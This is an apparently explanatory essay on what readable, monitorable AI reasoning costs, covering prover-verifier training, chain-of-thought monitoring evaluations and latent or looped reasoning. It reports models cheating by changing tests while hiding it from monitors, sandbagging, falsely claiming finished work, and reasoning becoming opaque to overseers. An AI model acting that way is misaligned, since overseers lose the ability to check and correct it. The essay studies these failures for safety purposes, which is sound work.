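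The most effective reward compared each solution's verifier score with the average for that problem. A solution below the average got −1, while one above it gained or lost points depending on whether it suited the prover's role. A correct but unconvincing solution therefore received the same penalty as an unconvincing wrong one. This discouraged methods that worked but that the verifier couldn't follow, which is one way a legibility tax can arise.

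The helpful prover improved half as much as the model rewarded only for correctness, so the tax was about 50%. Kim and Lee give final scores of roughly 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

Training the helpful prover to be legible to the small verifier also kept its solutions legible to people. Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions, half of them correct for each model. They dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on those from less heavily trained models. The correctness-only model had started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People judged the helpful prover's final solutions about as accurately as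 the starting model's, though no human rated anything during its training.

The 50% figure may be too high. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof, which may have limited accuracy unnecessarily. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was learning to be sneaky. If so, another way of training for legibility might avoid that drop. But grade-school problems have standard solutions that are easy to explain, so the loss of accuracy could be larger in subjects where the best methods are unfamiliar.

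The outcome also depends on the size of the verifier, the model that checks the solutions. When the verifier was a tenth the size of the smallest one that worked well, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard for people to follow.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for the same conflict in 12 finished models. They gave two weak models the start of a stronger model's successful reasoning and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be less useful to the weak models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness.

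The paper's conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth for accuracy, came first and third for usefulness. The 12 models also differ in size, training and how much they write, so we can't infer from the correlation what any one model would lose by writing more clearly.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee trained such a translator and nearly eliminated the accuracy lost by training for legibility. It is unclear whether the proof still describes how the solver reached its answer.

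The translator could keep the solver's method, because it reads the solver's working as well as the problem. But Kim and Lee rewarded it for giving the solver's final answer and for convincing a small verifier, so keeping the method earned no extra reward.

The danger is clearer when the solver's answer is wrong, because in the theoretical version of the game the translator must still argue for it as convincingly as possible. In practice, Kim and Lee instead penalised the more convincing arguments for wrong answers. They also noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured over time, which might make them clearer or might mean that they left out steps the solver had used. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

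To check whether the translation stays faithful, researchers could plant a hint in the solver's question, select cases where the solver's working openly relies on it, and see whether the translation mentions it. Training a translator to sound convincing would tend to reward it for leaving out "a professor told me the answer" and supplying a proof instead.

Separating the two jobs therefore makes it much easier to check whether an answer is right, but not to find out how the solver works, because an investigator still has to read its original text. Reconstructive explanation had the same weakness in expert systems.

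### Training a model to report its influences

In an early attempt to make reasoning more faithful, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had models break a question into smaller ones and answer each separately, without seeing the rest of the problem. A hint in the original question then had fewer ways to affect the smaller answers. On several tests, this reasoning was more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought but kept only some of the accuracy that a chain of thought provides. The loss makes sense, because hiding the rest of the problem also hides information that might legitimately help.

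Anwar and colleagues' model lost no accuracy on standard tests, but they trained it to be informative rather than faithful. A chain of thought that states what the model is about to do can be very informative without giving the real reason.

Rewarding faithfulness directly is harder because the developer has to know what influenced the answer. Developers can easily test the influence of a planted hint by comparing the model's answers with and without it, but they may have no such comparison for a pattern the model picked up from its training data. A model trained on planted hints might learn to mention that kind of hint and still omit everything else that influenced its answer.

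Admitting to using a hint takes only a sentence, so we should expect it to have little effect on a model's performance. It may still change the score if writing the sentence leads the model to reconsider its answer. Ignoring the hint will raise the score if the hint was wrong and lower it if the hint was right. Researchers usually plant wrong hints, so their tests may show honesty improving scores more than it would with users whose suggestions are mostly correct.

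### Does illegible text help a model think?

Some reasoning is oddly worded but easy to translate. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. Other passages seem meaningless, such as one from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions."

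If models need such passages, making them write clearly will reduce their accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose that tested whether models need them by removing the passages and asking for the answer again. The study found that performance fell considerably.

But part of Jose's evidence that leading models write illegibly came from a faulty copy of DeepSeek-R1. R1's weights are public, so various companies run it for customers. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Jose's experiments with another company's copy. The model answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how hard the reasoning was to read.

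| | Original copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning scored 7 or higher (very illegible) | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The more legible copy was also more accurate. In the original run, 42 of the 60 most illegible responses ended in a wrong answer. These results strongly suggest that much of the gibberish came from a badly configured model. Jose found the new results convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims were unsupported, but he still thinks the models got some use from their illegible reasoning.

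Both could be right, because an unclear passage may help a model more than no passage but less than a clear one. Removing text tests only whether the passage is better than nothing. It has the same problem as the deletion tests of faithfulness, since removing what a model has already written differs from training it to write something else. To measure how much rewarding legibility lowers a model's score, researchers would have to train the same model with and without that reward and compare the results.

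### Is some loss unavoidable?

Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of examples does. In their experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under imitation when the task required something the base model couldn't already do. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers can't make advanced models easier to monitor without harming performance.

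That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of drift. Sullivan and Koller measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The distributions cover answers as well as reasoning, so a model also counts as drifting if it is right more often than people.

Suppose people get a certain question right half the time. A model writes exactly as they do when they are right, and exactly as they do when they are wrong, but it is right 99% of the time. Its drift is:

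0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 1.6

The model's drift rises to about 3.9 if it is right 99.99% of the time and is infinite if it is always right, even though everything it writes is ordinary human prose. Limiting this kind of drift lowers the best possible score because it forces the model to keep making human mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that reasons as people do but answers correctly must be using words in a new sense. But the model could instead write correct reasoning more often than people do, in words people understand. Sullivan and Koller also say they have not established how much drift a practical level of performance requires. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must lose performance to keep its reasoning readable.

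### When the two rewards conflict

We can better predict the cost by asking whether the text that earns the second reward can also describe the work that earns the first.

Rewards for legible reasoning and for correct answers sometimes favour the same behaviour. If a grader gives marks for each sound step in a maths solution, a model that writes sound steps is also more likely to reach the right answer. The legibility tax may then be negative, meaning that training for legibility makes the model more accurate.

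Some requirements on how a model writes its reasoning don't limit what it can reason about. A model that has to write in capital letters can still describe any plan, including a plan to cheat. DeepSeek's language reward is similar because most reasoning can be written in either English or Chinese, and the measured drop in performance was small.

A reward for a model's output conflicts with a reward for its written reasoning when no honest reasoning can earn both. Suppose a coding model earns a reward for passing tests, and a monitor penalises it for writing about how to cheat on them. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. A strict length limit can cause a similar conflict if it forces a model to use abbreviations that a reader can't interpret.

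Experiments on a coding task and a coin-tracking task matched these predictions. Models became much harder to monitor when the rewards conflicted, but not when they agreed or were independent. Models were also harder to train with conflicting rewards, apparently because they tend to write out their reasoning on difficult problems unless something discourages it.

In the cheating example, the model's test score may not fall. A researcher who compared only scores would then find no loss of capability, even though the training had destroyed the faithfulness it was meant to protect. A small loss is therefore good news only if someone has also checked that the explanations are still faithful.

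The prover–verifier results also fit this account. Kirchner and colleagues used the same text to find the answer and to convince a weak reader, and those aims can conflict. Kim and Lee used a separate text for each aim, which removed most of the conflict and most of the loss in accuracy.

### A proof that people don't have to read

A mathematical result can be checkable without being readable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

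Nobody had to read the proof to verify it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, a 76,000-line version appeared, which a person reading one line per second could finish in about 21 hours. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

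The proof was read by a program, which cannot tire or be persuaded, so Claude was not limited to arguments that a person could follow in 45 seconds. The program can read the proof, but at 17 million lines it is practically illegible to people.

The proof is also a justification rather than a self-explanation. It shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true but doesn't record which ideas Claude tried or why it chose the ones that worked. Most people don't need that record for a theorem. A physician can't rely on Lean in the same way, because nobody knows how to state "this is the right drug for this patient" as something a computer could prove.

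## How much extra computing does monitorable reasoning need?

Developers can also try to make a model's reasoning more informative without changing its training, by using more computing to produce a longer chain of thought. The main evidence on how much this helps comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well a monitor, usually the company's GPT-5 Thinking model, could use other models' chains of thought to predict what those models had done.

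Guan and colleagues measured monitorability rather than faithfulness, which they consider too strict a requirement. Their follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The model's text omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow the reasoning.

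### Testing a monitor

To mark a monitor's predictions, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues arranged this in three ways, across 13 evaluations:

- **Intervention.** This works like a hint test, except that the monitor has to tell whether the change to the prompt affected the answer. In one case, a model diagnoses a patient from medical records, with or without the patient's own opinion of what is wrong.
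- **Process.** The researchers choose problems with few possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer through the theory of relativity, so a model that gets it right has almost certainly taken one of them. The monitor has to find that route in the text.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers check a fact about the output. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

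The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves alone

A monitor that flags 99% of cheating and leaves alone 99% of honest work scores 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if a model cheated only 1% of the time, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

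Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint changed. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model picks a certain option 25 times in 100 without a hint and 85 times with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of the 85, so a monitor that flags 60 gets the maximum detection score. But the model in the example follows the hint 80 times and picks the same option by chance 5 times. A monitor could therefore miss 20 of the 80 and still get the maximum, so the score can overstate how much the monitor detects. The problem is smaller when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint.

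### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Longer chains of thought were generally more monitorable. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer.

Longer reasoning didn't help equally on every task. Monitorability was very low when models judged who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes, a test of whether they side with the user. Monitors also missed real cases where a model's tools failed and it pretended to have finished the job. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie probably takes no reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no sign of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) extends the monitorability score to count only cases where the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, and still finds failures.

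Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability. In training runs for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with how much the models wrote.

Late in a run, a measurement fault made monitors seem to get worse at spotting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, so the score reflected random variation. The team now uses 18 of every 30 samples to decide whether an intervention had an effect and the other 12 to score the monitor. With that change, the late results no longer qualify for reporting.

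### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A larger model uses more computing for each word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models in which the largest used about 100 times as much computing in initial training as the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems, and compared how monitorable they were at equal test scores.

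A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a large one set to reason briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing in total. OpenAI marks the extra computing for a few examples on a chart but gives no overall ratio in its announcement. Any ratio would depend on the two models and how long each one reasons.

The calculation is simple, since the computing needed for each word is roughly proportional to the model's size. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 500 words per question, and one with 20 billion gets the same score by writing 5,000. These numbers are invented:

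computing ratio = (20 × 5,000) / (100 × 500) = 2

The developer pays a monitorability tax of 100%, even though the small model writes ten times as much.

OpenAI also uses the term when comparing the same choice with a different alternative. The developer could have spent the extra computing on letting the large model think for longer, which would have raised its score. Compared with that, the small model needs no extra computing but is slightly less capable.

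The ratio also leaves out delay, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model writes its words one after another. In the invented example, the user would wait twice as long even if the small model wrote each word five times as fast.

The trade is available only where a smaller model can match a larger one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that models with more training computing score higher for any given amount of text, and that the best scores need both a heavily trained model and long reasoning. A developer who wants the best available performance therefore has no smaller model to switch to, so there is no computing ratio to calculate.

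OpenAI's result is also preliminary. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the trade-off could be different in other subjects.

### Paying for the monitor

Running the monitor also takes computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored, with large differences between workloads. This figure includes reading chains of thought, running detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step, and using automated investigators to review its actions when something looks suspicious.

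If that percentage held for the small model in the example, the small model and its monitor would together use 2.4 times as much computing as the large model alone. But the large model would also need a monitor, so only part of the difference comes from choosing the small one.

Asking the model for more text after it has answered takes less computing. Guan and colleagues kept the original reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more informative than its reply.

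Developers can reserve these follow-up questions for suspicious cases. If they asked about 5% of responses, and each follow-up took half the computing of the original response, the total would rise by 2.5%. The method resembles reconstructive explanation, since the model may be producing a new account of what it did. But here the researchers checked the monitor's conclusions against what had happened, so a merely plausible account wouldn't have raised the score.

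### Gains given up in training

OpenAI had used "monitorability tax" in another sense nine months earlier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), the term meant the improvement a developer gives up by neither rewarding nor penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought.

Researchers trained a model to fix programs until a set of tests passed, but it could cheat by changing the tests. One version earned its reward by passing the tests, while another also had to avoid being flagged by a monitor that read its reasoning. The second version solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often.

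However, strong pressure on the reasoning text can make it less informative. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may have to leave the text alone and accept slightly weaker models or more expensive answers. In the formula for the capability tax, the free score is that of the model trained against the monitor. The constrained score is that of the model whose reasoning text was left alone, because its developer accepts these drawbacks to keep the reasoning informative.

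Extra computing didn't fully make up for the lost training gain. Baker and colleagues kept the monitor out of training and used it only to filter the model's attempts, discarding flagged ones until one passed or the model had made 32. Early in training, this still produced fewer honest solutions than training against the monitor. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts, so a developer could use 32 times the computing on a task and get nothing usable.

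### The pressure to write less

Developers also have a strong reason to shorten reasoning, because they pay for every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces. Anwar and colleagues measured how shortening the reasoning affects GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They rewarded correct answers and, when all eight attempts at a question were correct, penalised the attempts longer than the median. Another model then rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4.

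| | Before | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of reasoning | 681 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Monitorability, hard science questions | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| Correct, hard science questions | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Correct, AIME maths problems | 77.9% | 58.8% |

Anwar and colleagues describe the effect on performance as slight, which doesn't fit a loss of 19 points on AIME. The original model wrote three times as much as the shortened one, but much of the extra text helped it get the right answer, so monitorability doesn't account for all of the 200% increase.

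They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative. By their main measure, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. But in another table in the paper, the retrained model scores 3.47, no better than before, which makes the recovery less certain. Its accuracy on AIME rose only to 64.2%, so it did not regain most of the lost performance.

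### Can a weaker model do the reading?

A small monitor would reduce the computing that oversight needs, and developers may have to use a weaker monitor when their best model is stronger than any monitor they trust. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o check a much more capable reasoning model for two common ways of cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases when it could read the reasoning along with the actions, compared with 60% from the actions alone. Reading the reasoning made false alarms only slightly more common.

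Guan and colleagues found that larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer generally did better, and that longer reasoning helped more when monitors had access to the monitored model's chain of thought. All of their monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

Roytburg and colleagues used two weak models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, as readers of other models' reasoning. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average and ranked second of 12 models for usefulness to these readers, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 and ranked seventh. The most useful reasoning was often long and repetitive, so rewarding brevity could make reasoning harder for a small monitor to follow. But the ranking stayed similar after the researchers controlled for length (correlation 0.73), so length alone does not make reasoning useful.

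Finishing a problem is also a different task from catching misbehaviour. The usefulness of reasoning helped predict whether weak monitors could check it in maths and logic, but predicted this less well when the reasoning depended on facts.

### The newest models write less

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason to worry about the trends they had measured. The 2026 models gave OpenAI more reason to worry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most chain-of-thought lengths. Most of the gap is because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing.

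In several tests, the gap in monitorability largely closed when both models wrote at length. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by making Astra reason for longer. If Astra can already solve the problem without the extra words, the extra computing would serve monitorability more purely than it did in the shortening experiment.

Even when Astra's reasoning was long, it often looked like an independent medical case for a diagnosis that the patient's opinion had influenced. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor given only those answers did better with Astra on this test.

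In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study used two imperfect stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there. Better initial training and some design changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. The December finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability may therefore not hold for newer models, and monitorable reasoning may require more extra computing as models need fewer words to do the same work.

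## How much would models gain by reasoning without words?

If Astra can do the same work with fewer words, a model that used no words might do even better. Developers who rule out such models to keep reasoning readable would give up any improvement they offered.

### Why writing helps

Few people can multiply 8,734 by 6,892 in their heads. Andresen explains in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that they have nowhere to put the intermediate results. Someone who writes down 17,468, the product of 8,734 and 2, can forget it and start on the next step. A language model's chain of thought also stores intermediate results.

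Each layer of a transformer can use results only from the layers below it, so a model with L layers can take at most L steps in sequence before it produces a token, however long the prompt is. The new token is then fed into the first layer, and the next L steps can build on it. If the model writes T tokens before answering, the longest possible chain is about L × T steps.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts for comparing real models. It is the longest chain of steps that doesn't pass through anything readable. For an invented model with 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, the counts are roughly:

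| Design | Longest chain of steps | Longest unreadable stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that answers at once | L = 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens first | L × T = 100,000 | 100 |
| Model whose layers also pass results sideways, from each token to the next | L + T = 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Model that feeds its internal state back 1,000 times instead of writing | L × T = 100,000 | 100,000 |

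The L + T count comes from *Opaque serial depth* and assumes that the sideways model reads 1,000 tokens and writes none. All of these counts are upper limits. Small transformers trained on a simple task have needed about three extra layers to learn each extra step, so a real model with 100 layers probably performs far fewer than 100 useful steps.

### What models can do without writing

Kimi-K2.5 could hardly do grade-school maths without writing out its reasoning, but other models can do much more. Evaluators describe this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems without written reasoning, and that the horizon was doubling about every nine months. A model estimated the human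 times.

At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute measured about 30 minutes for Astra, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. The institute cautioned that it had little time for the test and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

Even 30 minutes is far below what Astra can do when it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The two tests measure different things, so we can't calculate the gap between them, but it seems clear that the model still needs text for its most difficult work.

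Some of the improvement in what models can do without writing out their reasoning comes from better initial training, as OpenAI found in November. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this. Even a developer who refuses every latent design will therefore end up with models that do more of their work without writing it out. Developers don't give up that part of the improvement by keeping reasoning readable.

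### How much fits in a word?

Words might also hold a model back because each one carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) carries at most 17 bits. If the model's internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, it takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. Andresen puts the compression at more than 1,000 to 1 and concludes that much of the information is lost.

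That comparison exaggerates the loss. Many of the 65,536 bits record more precision than the model needs, so they make no difference to what it does next. The model also keeps its internal state after it writes a word. When it processes later tokens, it can read that state through attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens, but only in layers above the one that produced it. Only information that returns to the first layer has to pass through the word. The model can send more back by writing more words, up to 17,000 bits in 1,000 tokens, although predictable words carry far less than the maximum.

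Reasoning in words limits a model most before it has settled on a next step. An internal state can represent several possible steps at once, but a written sentence usually commits the model to one.

### Feeding the internal state back

The best-known attempt to remove this limit is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary model turns its final internal state into a word and reads the word back in. Coconut skips the word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general formula for such methods, which in simplified form is:

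next input = g(final internal state)

Here g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned conversion. After a set number of these latent steps, the model goes back to producing words. Hao's team trained the model in stages, starting with fully written solutions and gradually replacing the written steps with latent ones.

They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One test was grade-school maths. Another, ProsQA, used logic puzzles in which the model had to find a route through a web of invented categories. The lengths below count words and latent steps together, including the answer:

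| | Maths score | Length | ProsQA score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training stages, but no latent steps | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |

With Coconut as the free system and the model that answers immediately as the baseline, the capability tax on written reasoning is 96% for ProsQA and −50% for maths. Requiring written reasoning would have removed nearly all of Coconut's gain on the ProsQA puzzles, but on the maths problems written reasoning did better than Coconut.

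The 96% is weaker evidence for latent reasoning than it looks, because a model that went through the same training stages but used no latent steps (last row) did almost as well on ProsQA as Coconut. Most of the gain there seems to have come from the training rather than from reasoning in internal states. On maths, the latent steps did help, but Coconut still scored lower than a model that wrote out its reasoning.

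There is a theoretical reason to expect larger gains. Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links. Their two-layer transformer keeps all the points it has reached so far in a single internal state, and each latent step adds every point one link further on. If every reachable point is at most D links away, D steps are enough. For a network of n points, the best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning takes on the order of n² tokens. With 100 points and a D of 10, that is 10 latent steps against roughly 10,000 tokens.

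Nobody has shown that written reasoning must take as long as it does in the best known result. A written chain of thought can also list several possibilities ("so far we can reach B, C and F") before extending any of them, though latent steps can store the list much more compactly. A proof that a suitable transformer exists also doesn't show that training will find it.

Later methods have caught up with written reasoning on some tests. CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into latent steps. On grade-school maths, it roughly matched written reasoning in a model of GPT-2's size while using about a third as many steps. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Thought Flow* that their method beat both written reasoning and other latent methods. Their headline figures, 9.5% better accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, are relative to other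 latent methods, so we can't use them to calculate how much models lose by reasoning in words.

*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to save computing. An ordinary model scores every word in its vocabulary at each step, but this one does a much smaller calculation instead until it is ready to answer. In models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, this raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would be right, however many attempts the model had. Scoring the vocabulary is a larger share of the work in a small model than in a large one, so a leading model would probably save proportionally less.

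All of this evidence comes from small models and short problems. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that latent methods typically use only about 10 latent steps. In the 100-layer example, 10 latent steps plus the answer would allow a chain of about 1,100 steps, compared with 100,000 for a model that wrote 1,000 tokens. Such a method may solve school maths problems efficiently but be unable to replace the long written reasoning that today's models use on hard problems.

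### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth, also called looping, lets a model do more computation before each word while still reasoning in words. The model runs some of its layers several times, passing the result of each run back to the start of the loop. Looping k layers r times gives k × r steps with the parameters of only k layers.

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built a model of this kind, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers repeated, and two more layers produced the output, so 32 repetitions gave Huginn an effective depth of 132 layers. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions, up to about the amount of computation used by an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

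ByteDance's Ouro models were trained on much more text, 7.7 trillion tokens. The company reported in 2025 that versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Ouro saves a lot of memory but much less computing, because it runs its layers up to four times. The larger version does about as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters.

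Looped models are also easier to train than models that use Coconut's method. An ordinary model initially trains on existing text, so it can predict every token in a passage at the same time. Andresen explains that if each prediction needs an internal state from the previous one, the model has to make the predictions one after another, which leaves most of the hardware idle. A looped model can avoid this by repeating its layers within each token, so it still processes all the tokens together.

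### Did OpenAI put it in Astra?

When Andresen wrote, no major developer had released a competitive model that reasoned without words. OpenAI's Astra may have changed that slightly. On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra was built with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning.) Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

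OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 could take 100 steps before each token, Astra could take at most 200. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used looping, and OpenAI researchers said it was not a neuralese model. On this account, Astra still has to write out long reasoning but can do somewhat more computation between words.

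Pachocki's figure leaves open whether the unreadable chain could grow as the response gets longer. In some looped designs, the early repetitions for a new token can use results from the late repetitions for earlier tokens. Those results could then return to the start of the loop without passing through a word, which would let the chain keep growing. A limit on the steps per token would not rule this out, but a limit on the steps in the whole response would.

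We also can't tell how much Astra gained from looping. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor. But OpenAI also changed the model's initial training and reinforcement learning.

Raschka doubts that looping made Astra's reasoning shorter. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less whatever its design. Raschka points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and nobody takes this as evidence that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

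This explains shorter text well, but not the 30-minute time horizon, which measures what Astra can do with no text at all. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicted 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability and suggests that something else contributed. Looping could be part of it, and might help more than the added depth suggests, because each repetition gives the model another chance to look up a fact stored in its early layers. But if Astra had seen the test problems before, its true time horizon may be much closer to the predicted range.

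### Would the gain be large enough to matter?

Andresen thinks readable reasoning is only a small disadvantage today because nobody has found an efficient way to train models to reason without words. If someone does, a company that keeps its models' reasoning in words could fall behind its competitors in speed, price and ability. Greenblatt has a similar worry about Astra. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the number of repetitions might work like a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up.

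More reasoning without words would help only if the model kept improving, and Huginn's gains levelled off. Words also have advantages that more hardware won't remove. Once a model has written 17,468, that number stays exact, while small errors in an internal state can build up from step to step. Models also have an enormous supply of human reasoning to imitate, all of it in words.

Another advantage of written reasoning is its randomness. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning compared 16 attempts at each question, which differed because the model chose its words partly at random. Zou and colleagues observe that most latent methods learn a fixed path or simply maximize reward. If a model's path is fixed, all 16 attempts will contain the same reasoning and the algorithm will have nothing to compare. Zou and colleagues' own method adds random variation to the latent steps, so this problem looks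 solvable.

A model might reason both in words and without them. Commenting on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), nostalgebraist asked whether latent and written reasoning are then substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a model that already writes at length will gain little from latent steps. If they are complements, giving up latent steps would sacrifice more performance, but a developer who adopts them would still have a reason to let the model write.

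Developers could also train models to do more of their reasoning in text. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes doing this by training a model to stop early when it doesn't need all its layers to choose the next token. Its preliminary results show a "minimal capabilities hit". If that held for a leading model, models could manage without some of the silent reasoning they do now.

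In its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer designs that need words for long reasoning, other things being equal, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states as from its written reasoning. It gives the example of turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. The brief gives no advice for cases where the gain is large.

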